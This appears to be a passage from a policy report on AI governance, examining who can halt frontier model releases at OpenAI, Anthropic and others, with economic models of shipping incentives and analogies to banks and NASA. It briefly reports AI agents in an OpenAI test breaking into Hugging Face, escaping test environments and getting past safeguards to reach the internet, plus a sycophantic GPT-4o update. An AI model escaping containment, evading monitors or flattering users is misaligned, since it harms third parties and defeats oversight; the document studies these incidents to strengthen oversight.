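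The committee's written powers became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

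This is a broad veto, because the committee doesn't have to show that a model has crossed a threshold. In principle, it could have held back the GPT-4o update because of the testers' unease alone. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School expected the committee to have a "pretty active role".

Whether the committee can stop work inside the company is less clear. The clause on halting mentions the release of models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test. The approval right might cover such a test, since the committee oversees development as well as deployment, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. California also described the approval right as "consistent with current practice", but outsiders don't know what that practice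 was.

The agreements protect the committee's independence more than its access to information. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. He receives everything the company regularly gives its directors, plus any other safety information it gives them. However, the agreements don't entitle him to search alerts that management hasn't passed on.

Staff could help with this. Lopatto and Field reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in 2026 that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Those people work for the company. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, found no public evidence that anyone works for the committee, according to its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). The committee could get staff if the nonprofit asked, because the company must give the nonprofit whatever it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about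 what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board.

Both states tried to reduce this overlap. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives OpenAI a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named the second when the critics compiled their report. On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and later founded a research group that studies how to control AI. His appointment would satisfy the condition if he stays off the company's board.

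Christiano is probably better able than most directors to notice when a safety briefing leaves something out. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". But the directors serve part-time, and one expert member can't replace a staff.

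### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

The 2025 version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, formal responsibility for overseeing how the company carries it out. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Sharing this decision gives the officer more power than OpenAI's advisers have. But the chief executive is the officer's boss, so the officer would struggle to win a lasting disagreement between them.

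The Trust is a separate body with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes its original design, in which it had five trustees and would gain the power to elect a majority of the board within four years. That power is large but slow to use, because trustees who disliked a launch would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. By then, millions of people might be using the model.

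Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has since given the Trust more direct ways to get information. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust can now request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. It can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses, and the company must brief it regularly. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the changes make the Trust more likely to be informed but don't give it a general veto.

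The Trust does have a say in one kind of case, when Anthropic justifies a release partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already cause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Trust must both give their approval in such cases. A second approval makes sense here because nearly any release looks acceptable if enough competitors are doing the same thing.

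### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers publish less about who decides. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable, once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. The "appropriate corporate governance body" must find the safety case adequate before general release. Google has several internal councils that could make this decision, all made up of its own people. The 2025 version also extends these reviews to some large internal deployments.

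Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), executive officers or their delegates receive a recommendation and make the final decision. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) gives the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) mentions "risk owners" and possible temporary shutdowns, but doesn't identify who would order one.

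| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Own staff for the overseeing body | Direct access to monitoring data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | Safety and Security Committee, nonprofit board | None known | Not stated; the chair receives what directors receive |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Board; the Trust through the board, or directly in marginal-risk cases | Not stated | Not stated; the Trust gets briefings and can request outside review |
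| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An internal governance body | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | Not stated | No separate body named | Not applicable |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | A leadership team | Not stated | No separate body named | Not applicable |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No separate body named | Not applicable |

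Even where the power to overrule a decision is listed as "Not stated", a company's board can overrule it by instructing or dismissing executives. But boards tend not to use this general power in individual launches. None of the six companies publicly promises an overseeing body its own access to monitoring data. Providing that access would cost little compared with hiring reviewers, because the companies already collect the data.

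### What the frameworks oblige companies to do

A frontier safety framework can strengthen an objection to a release. Someone who thinks a model has crossed a threshold can cite a published promise, and executives then have to explain why it doesn't apply.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards are. The commitment to halt is the strongest in the document because it covers a model that nobody outside the company has used.

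OpenAI's framework covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so nobody could have used it to block the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The executives who decide on releases also decide on changes to the framework. They may lower the required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without those safeguards, provided they say so publicly and stay stricter than the competitor.

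In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The critics at Not For Private Gain call it a watered-down version of the first, because it lacks the commitment to halt development and mostly covers models released outside the company. However, its threshold for the risks it counts is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, though OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

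Anthropic has moved from requiring itself to pause towards leaving itself free to do so. Its first policy, from 2023, implicitly required it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, according to the company's explanation quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. That freedom may help executives who want to pause, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to stop a launch the executives support, because the employee would need to show that the executives had broken a promise.

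### Microsoft's test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose approval both companies formally needed before releasing their most capable models. Late in 2022, Microsoft began testing a GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine in India, before OpenAI had released the model.

Kevin Roose (2024) reported the case in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, for *The New York Times*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told him that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. A Microsoft spokesman told Roose that the Indian tests had not used OpenAI's models. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's (2025) biography of Altman, supports Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft lacked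 the board's approval.

Hagey adds that OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked whether he knew about it. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned it during the meeting.

On these accounts the safety board failed twice. Its veto didn't work because no technical lock stopped Microsoft from running the test without the board's approval. Once users had complained, the board could have demanded that Microsoft withdraw the model, but it seems not to have tried. Those complaints were a crude form of monitoring and had already supplied evidence of the model's strange behaviour. A company can prevent the first failure by having its deployment software block every launch, including one called a test, until the approving body has signed off.

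### The failed removal of Sam Altman

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had an even stronger formal power, the right to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, they removed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

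The board did not dismiss Altman to block a launch. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety. But part of the distrust was about safety approvals. Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

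A similar dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched shortly before the dismissal. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified in the Musk trial that Altman had been dishonest about the launch and had misrepresented the legal department's position, according to a report carried by Sarkari Forms. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance called by Musk's side, assumed that the lawyer's account was true and said that a board cannot accept such conduct, as Piedmont Exedra reported.

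If the directors' version is right, they lacked real authority over releases because they lacked information, as Aghion and Tirole describe. They could overrule the chief executive on any release, but only if they knew about it and knew whether the safety checks had taken place. Toner later said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The directors had the legal right to remove Altman and knew enough to want to, but the dismissal failed because the employees could make the company worthless by leaving. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of shares. Others worried about the company's survival. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Someone who cared a great deal about safety could reasonably support Altman if they thought the company would otherwise collapse.

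The power to dismiss the chief executive is a poor substitute for a veto on individual releases. A board with only that power will tolerate many questionable launches before using it. Delaying one model for three weeks threatens far fewer jobs, so a committee can do it more often and with less resistance.

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI held back several pieces of work at once, which makes this the best recent test of the arrangements for blocking a release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

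| What OpenAI held back | What triggered it | Who decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Not named | Training resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two developments | Not named | The run restarted on 28 August |
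| Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Capability tests and expert assessments | Not named | OpenAI released Astra in early September |

The Astra decision was the first to become public. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that as of the night before, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking capability. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

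On 18 August OpenAI announced the pause in reinforcement learning. It used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with its own post, which named the break-in first of the two developments behind the changes. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had also stopped its models from working in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet. The break-in was very probably a large part of the reason for the changes, even if the evidence about Astra would have forced some of them anyway.

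OpenAI did not identify who made any of these decisions, and its posts use "we" throughout. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designate would normally decide, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee may have insisted on the pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards. The critics asked OpenAI to disclose the committee's part in the events around Hugging Face, including whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes from test environments.

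The committee had a clearer role in Astra's release, since it has the final say on whether OpenAI launches a new model. Astra came out in early September, shortly before Christiano joined, so he had no vote on it. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee asked for changes before the release. How long the pause delayed Astra is also unclear, because OpenAI had not announced a launch date. Only about four weeks passed between the warning on 7 August and the release.

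The framework did influence what happened. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out danger, without waiting for proof, so the default was to hold. But on a strict reading, OpenAI didn't follow the framework completely. The framework calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI let some Astra training continue under controls that it was still working out. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising these controls "at the moment of need". OpenAI could answer that it had not confirmed the Critical rating and that the continuing work met its new security rules. Both readings are plausible, and the framework lets OpenAI's own leadership choose between them.

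OpenAI learned by testing that Astra could break into well-protected systems. Monitoring alone would not have led to the Astra decision, because it detects what a model does, and a model with this ability triggers no alert until it tries to break in. Testing also gives a company time to improve its security before an incident, which an alert about an attack in progress does not.

Better monitoring would have helped in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. But Axios reports that on-call staff had already seen suspicious activity on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. A clearer alert might have led them to stop that evaluation, but it would not have let them stop the company's largest training run for weeks or rebuild its research network. Those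 decisions disrupt other teams' plans, so someone with authority over the research schedule has to make them.

On 18 August, while the largest run was paused, OpenAI was still running smaller experiments to gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. It restarted the run ten days later. It may have found good evidence by then, but it hasn't said what result would have kept the run on hold or who judged the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI restarted the run when it did because of the evidence or the schedule.

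Other companies have been no more open about who decides. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. But Anthropic has also suspended some of its riskier training environments after incidents, so Anthropic and OpenAI may differ less than this statement suggests.

### Has a committee ever blocked a launch against executives' wishes?

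There seems to be no public case of a release being blocked at a leading AI developer. The closest example comes from Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes. Kolter said OpenAI's committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and its requests for more information had held up other models "many other times". He said the committee had met no pushback.

This is evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. It doesn't show what would happen in a serious conflict, since executives who accept a delay without complaint may have thought it reasonable or minor. Kolter didn't name the models or say how long the delays were. His description would fit both a week's wait for a missing test result and a month's wait over a dangerous flaw.

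Somewhat closer cases exist outside frontier models. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin (2021) reported for Reuters, in *Money, mimicry and mind control*, that Google's cloud business turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide who should get loans. An internal review committee had worried that the system would discriminate by race or gender. The committee stopped a project with a paying customer, which shows that internal review can cost a company revenue. But this was a single contract, and senior executives may have been happy to drop it.

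The lack of public cases is weak evidence that committees never win such disputes. A company has little reason to announce that its directors overruled its chief executive, and a sensible executive who expects a veto will withdraw the model before the vote. Effective and useless committees might therefore both have no recorded vetoes. Companies could help outsiders tell them apart by publishing each year how often the committee asked for a delay, how long each delay lasted and whether management had first recommended a launch. They could do this without naming the models.

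Under the 2025 agreements, the OpenAI nonprofit's committee is supposed to have the final say on safety, but the nonprofit's chairman may not think of safety as the nonprofit's job. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the commercial company, testified that the company is the part that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may have been loose wording.

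### The case for leaving the decision with the chief executive

Many companies leave the final decision with the chief executive. One good argument for this is that a chief executive can act within hours. OpenAI announced its restrictions on Astra the day after it concluded that they might be necessary, and a committee of part-time directors might have needed several days to meet.

A company can let the chief executive halt anything alone and still require the committee's agreement before a major launch or restart. Speed is a much stronger reason to let the chief executive stop a release than to let them approve one, because a flawed model can do harm while the committee arranges to meet, but delaying a launch by a week usually costs only money. The company can write a separate rule for exceptions such as urgent security fixes.

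A second argument is that one person should answer for the result. If a committee shares the decision, each member can blame the others, and the executives can blame the committee. This is a serious problem when the committee makes the whole decision, but less so when it only holds a veto, because the chief executive still has to propose and defend the launch. The section on accountable owners covers how to assign that responsibility.

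The chief executive also has the most complete information. Directors see a model a few times a year, whereas the chief executive can speak to researchers, lawyers and security staff every day and knows what competitors are about to release. A committee that blocks launches without understanding them could do harm, for instance by holding back a model with better safeguards than the one it would replace.

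But the chief executive's advantage comes partly from the company's own choices about who sees what. The committee could read the same monitoring data if it had access and people to analyse it. Chief executives can also lack information, because they hear about problems through managers who may want to launch. NASA's most senior officials, for example, never heard the argument over Challenger's O-rings before the launch. A committee with its own staff would give warnings another way to reach the top of the company.

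Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, gives a commercial reason to trust the company. He writes that "safety is the product", because customers will abandon a company whose models are unreliable, so OpenAI has its own reasons to stop and fix them. This incentive probably works for faults that customers notice, but it works badly for flaws they like, such as sycophancy. It also works badly for harm to outsiders, such as the break-in that Hugging Face suffered during OpenAI's test.

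An invented example shows what a second decision-maker adds. Suppose a chief executive fails to notice 30% of serious flaws, and a committee with its own staff and data fails to notice 40%. If either can block a release and their mistakes are independent, a flawed model gets through only when both miss the flaw:

0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

The share of flawed models released falls from 30% to 12%, even though the committee is worse at spotting flaws than the chief executive. If the committee knows only what the chief executive tells it, it misses nearly all the flaws the chief executive misses, and the share stays close to 30%.

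The company pays for this with more needless delays. If the chief executive wrongly holds back 5% of good releases and the committee wrongly holds back 10%, also independently, together they hold back 14.5%:

1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.145

Delaying about one good release in seven seems acceptable for a model like Astra, which might help people break into well-protected systems, provided the committee has enough staff and data to find problems the executives have missed. That rate would be too high for routine updates.

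## Shipping incentives and the separation of halt authority from them

The last calculation assumed that a chief executive who notices a serious flaw will hold the model back, but they may launch it anyway if a delay would hurt them more than a failure would. Adding a second decision-maker helps little if the same rewards apply to both.

### A threshold that depends on who pays

The rule for pausing a run also applies to a launch. If *D* is the cost of the delay and *L* the loss from shipping a flawed model, the company should hold the model when *p*, the chance that the warning is real, is high enough:

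*p* > *D* / *L*

If a delay costs $20 million and a failure would cost $500 million, the developer should hold the model whenever the chance of failure is above 4%.

The person who decides rarely bears these costs in that proportion. A delay hurts at once, because the executive misses a launch date, a revenue target and perhaps a bonus. The loss comes later, if it comes at all. Much of it falls on users or other companies, and by then the executive may have another job. Suppose she bears the whole of *D* but only a share *s* of *L*. She then holds the model only when:

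*p* > *D* / (*s* × *L*)

If *s* is 0.2, her threshold is 20 / (0.2 × 500), or 20%, so she ships every model whose warning has between a 4% and a 20% chance of being real. Over 100 such releases, each with a 10% chance of a real problem, about ten would fail and cost $5 billion in total. Holding all 100 would have cost $2 billion. She bears only $1 billion of the $5 billion, so shipping looks cheaper to her.

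People who want a launch tend to find reasons to doubt a warning, even if they aren't cynical. If the chance of a real problem is 30% and the person deciding on the release persuades herself it is 15%, she ships the model. If her threshold for holding a release had been a 4% chance of a problem, she would have held it despite the wishful thinking.

A reviewer can have the opposite problem, if her colleagues blame her for any harm she lets through and nobody ever blames her for a delay. To cover both cases, let *t* be the share of the delay cost that the decision-maker bears:

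*p* > (*t* × *D*) / (*s* × *L*)

| Invented decision-maker | Share of delay cost (*t*) | Share of loss (*s*) | Holds the model when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears everything | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Executive with a launch target | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Reviewer blamed mostly for harm | 5% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Reviewer with a small share of both | 1% | 1% | 4% |

The reviewer with the 0.4% threshold would hold back 100 minor updates that each have a 1% chance of a serious fault. That would cost $2 billion and prevent, on average, one failure costing $500 million. If *t* is zero, she holds back everything that isn't certainly safe.

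The last row of the table suggests that a reviewer doesn't need a large personal stake to decide well, as long as delays and failures affect her in the right proportion. Giving halt authority to someone with no interest in shipping would be a mistake for routine updates, but it does much less damage when the possible loss is enormous. If a failure would cost $50 billion, the right threshold is 0.04%, and almost any credible warning justifies a delay of this kind.

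### Warnings and release dates at OpenAI

AI companies don't publish how they reward the people who decide on releases, so outsiders can't estimate *s*. Most of the evidence about incentives comes from employees, many of them anonymous.

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The reporters saw the messages in this exchange.

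The two employees said that OpenAI took no extra safety measures afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that the company had ignored them or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes every such report seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognises that it needs to move faster.

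The executives' reported answer concerned the schedule. They seem to have treated the delay itself as decisive, rather than disputing *p* by arguing that the monitoring was good enough. The newspaper may have left out part of the exchange, and it isn't clear that the emails concerned the tests that later went wrong. But the complaint was accurate in one important respect, since OpenAI was not running its monitors for agents' written reasoning on the evaluations from which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

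Employees also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman is not deeply involved. If so, the authority to halt testing belongs partly to an executive who also helps run the business, including its launches.

Shipping pressure doesn't explain every ignored warning. Researchers from the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July 2026 how they could break into its systems, and the company at first questioned their methods. Stuckey later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. 凤凰网 also recounts that another researcher said OpenAI didn't answer his report of a flaw in ChatGPT until he contacted friends at the company. No launch depended on either report. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five unnamed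 people who said staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when OpenAI had far less to sell. Some of these failures look more like ordinary disorganisation in a fast-growing company, which a separate halt authority would do little to fix.

Release dates had put pressure on safety work before. In May 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week. Three unnamed people told the Washington Post that safety staff felt pressure to finish by a launch date that leaders had already set. One of them said "We basically failed at the process", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. An unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team gave a milder account in the Sun Journal, saying that a week was enough to complete the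 tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, had noticed a pattern of rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date".

The invitations don't prove that the tests were a formality, because a company can cancel a party. But once leaders have announced a date and people have planned around it, anyone who finds a problem has to argue for changing the plan.

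### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In October 2026 he announced his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*, writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks necessary, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

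Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He argues that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

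Deployment monitoring is part of iterative deployment, so his argument applies to it too. Trial and error works well when a failure is small and the company can reverse it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was bad, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. If a single failure could cause a disaster, evidence that arrives only after launch comes too late, however quickly the company acts on it.

Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He said that while at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. This claim is specific enough that OpenAI could easily rebut it if it were wrong.

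Robinson blames culture more than rules. If he is right, moving reviewers to another part of the organisation will achieve less than supporters of the move hope, because the people around them will still admire whoever ships fastest. Some online commenters asked how much money Robinson had made from OpenAI before he spoke out, which is a fair question but has little bearing on whether his description is accurate.

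An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had some recent evidence for this. In the week before the essay appeared, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. It also paused the training of its most advanced models after one of them got past new safeguards and reached the internet.

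These decisions show that the incentive to launch doesn't always prevail. They also fit the formula, because the Hugging Face attack had made OpenAI's failures front-page news. A second attack would have driven away far more customers and brought far more lawsuits and regulation than the first, so the company's share of any further loss had risen and its threshold for holding a model should have fallen. That threshold may rise again when public attention fades.

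In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen unnamed people had described similar worries at both companies. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The fear about executives is a prediction about future decisions, and unhappy employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, but two dozen is a large number of sources for a story of this kind.

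OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company may hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security work.

### Shorter gaps between releases

The median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in the first months of 2026, according to an unnamed tracker cited by R&D World (2026). Because the figures come from a single tracker and depend on what counts as a frontier release, they are better evidence of the trend than of the exact gap.

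At 2023's gap of 170 days between models, a developer makes about two release decisions a year. At the current gap of 49 days, it makes seven or eight. A two-week hold took up 8% of the earlier gap and takes up 29% of the current one. If a thorough review takes six weeks, reviewers in 2023 had four months left before the next model, and now they have one week.

Frequent releases could make delaying a model either more or less damaging to a company. Each new model is a smaller step, so customers lose less by waiting for it. But rivals are also releasing more often, so a company that holds a model for two weeks is more likely to see a competitor launch first.

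Deployment monitoring also suffers because some problems, such as users' growing dependence on a chatbot, take months to show up. With a 49-day gap between releases, the evidence about one model may not be clear until the company has moved its users to the next and the engineers who built the first are busy with the third. The people who launched the flawed model then have even less reason to expect the flaw to count against them.

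### Five parts of separation

A separate reporting line does not by itself make a company's reviewers independent of the product team, which can influence them in several other ways.

A reviewer's reporting line determines who can tell them to drop an objection. Reporting to the chief executive is better than reporting to the head of product, but the chief executive also answers for revenue. Only a board or one of its committees can receive the objection without having a launch target to meet, though the board also wants the company to make money.

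Whoever pays for the reviewers' staff and computing power can weaken the reviewers without overruling them. A product division that dislikes their findings can leave their vacancies unfilled. A separate budget, which the board sets for at least a year ahead, prevents this. OpenAI's Superalignment team had to ask leaders for chips, and they reportedly kept refusing.

Bonuses, promotions and shares are not equally harmful incentives. Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of the company's stock and would receive a $100,000 bonus for launching on time. If a delay lowers the company's value by 0.1%, she loses $2,000 on her stock and 50 times as much by missing the bonus. Her shares also give her some reason for caution, since a disaster could make them worthless. Companies should therefore abolish launch bonuses for reviewers before they worry about stock. European Union banking law takes this approach,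 requiring banks to pay risk and compliance staff according to their own objectives, independently of how the units they oversee perform.

Promotion incentives are harder to regulate than bonuses. A reviewer who hopes to run a product team in two years knows she will need the good opinion of the product leaders whose releases she reviews.

Who appoints and dismisses a reviewer matters because a reviewer who expects to lose her job over an objection may not raise it. HBOS, a British bank, dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, in 2004. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned that the bank was growing too fast, and that his replacement came from sales and had no experience of managing risk. HBOS answered that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated his claims and found them without merit. The bank needed a rescue in 2008. In *An Accident Waiting to Happen*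 (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the bank's risk directors lacked status and expertise and hoped for promotion to other parts of the bank, and it blamed the design of the job more than the people in it.

European law forbids banks from removing their head of risk without the approval of the directors who supervise management. No leading AI company is known to have given its safety reviewers the same protection. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, and the company and the researchers dispute the reasons (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

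Finally, reviewers need direct access to monitoring data, which none of the large developers publicly promises. Even a reviewer whose job is secure can approve a flawed model if the product team chooses what she sees.

### Risk officers at banks

The best quantitative evidence on whether it works to separate halt authority from shipping incentives comes from banks. Traders and lenders earn money by taking risks, and many banks have a chief risk officer whose job is to restrain them.

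In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong the risk management function was at about 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's. Scores also depended on how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met.

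Banks that scored well before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which is the average loss on a bank's shares during its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

These findings are correlations. A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, and the officer would then get credit for the board's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks but not the effect of a new chief executive who is more careful in every respect.

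The index also measures a risk officer's importance more than their separation from the bank's profits. An officer with a large bonus tied to those profits would score well, even though separation is meant to prevent such bonuses. The study is therefore better evidence for giving reviewers rank and resources than for cutting their link to profits.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested the reporting line more directly in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. They compared American banks' return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) and their share returns from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board lost significantly less than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, were mostly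 unrelated or negatively related to performance.

The contrast suggests that an independent board does little unless someone who understands the risks reports to it. But this is also a correlation from a single crisis, and banks that chose the unusual reporting line may have differed in other ways. Share returns leave out losses that fell on taxpayers and borrowers.

Another remedy is to leave the decision with the executive and make her bear more of the loss, for instance by paying her in shares. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that banks whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and by some measures did worse. Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so an executive who thinks exactly like a shareholder will still ignore part of *L*. Paying bonuses years later, and only if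 nothing has gone badly wrong, seems more promising. In the earlier example, raising the executive's share of the loss from 0.2 to 0.4 would lower her threshold from 20% to 10%.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA's safety reviewers were weak at the time of the Challenger accident and, according to investigators, weak again when the shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. Foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers rejected the requests or did not pursue them.

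The *Report* of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) described how NASA was trying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and how some managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. The shuttle programme also paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it. The Board thought this let cost and schedule influence safety decisions without anyone intending it.

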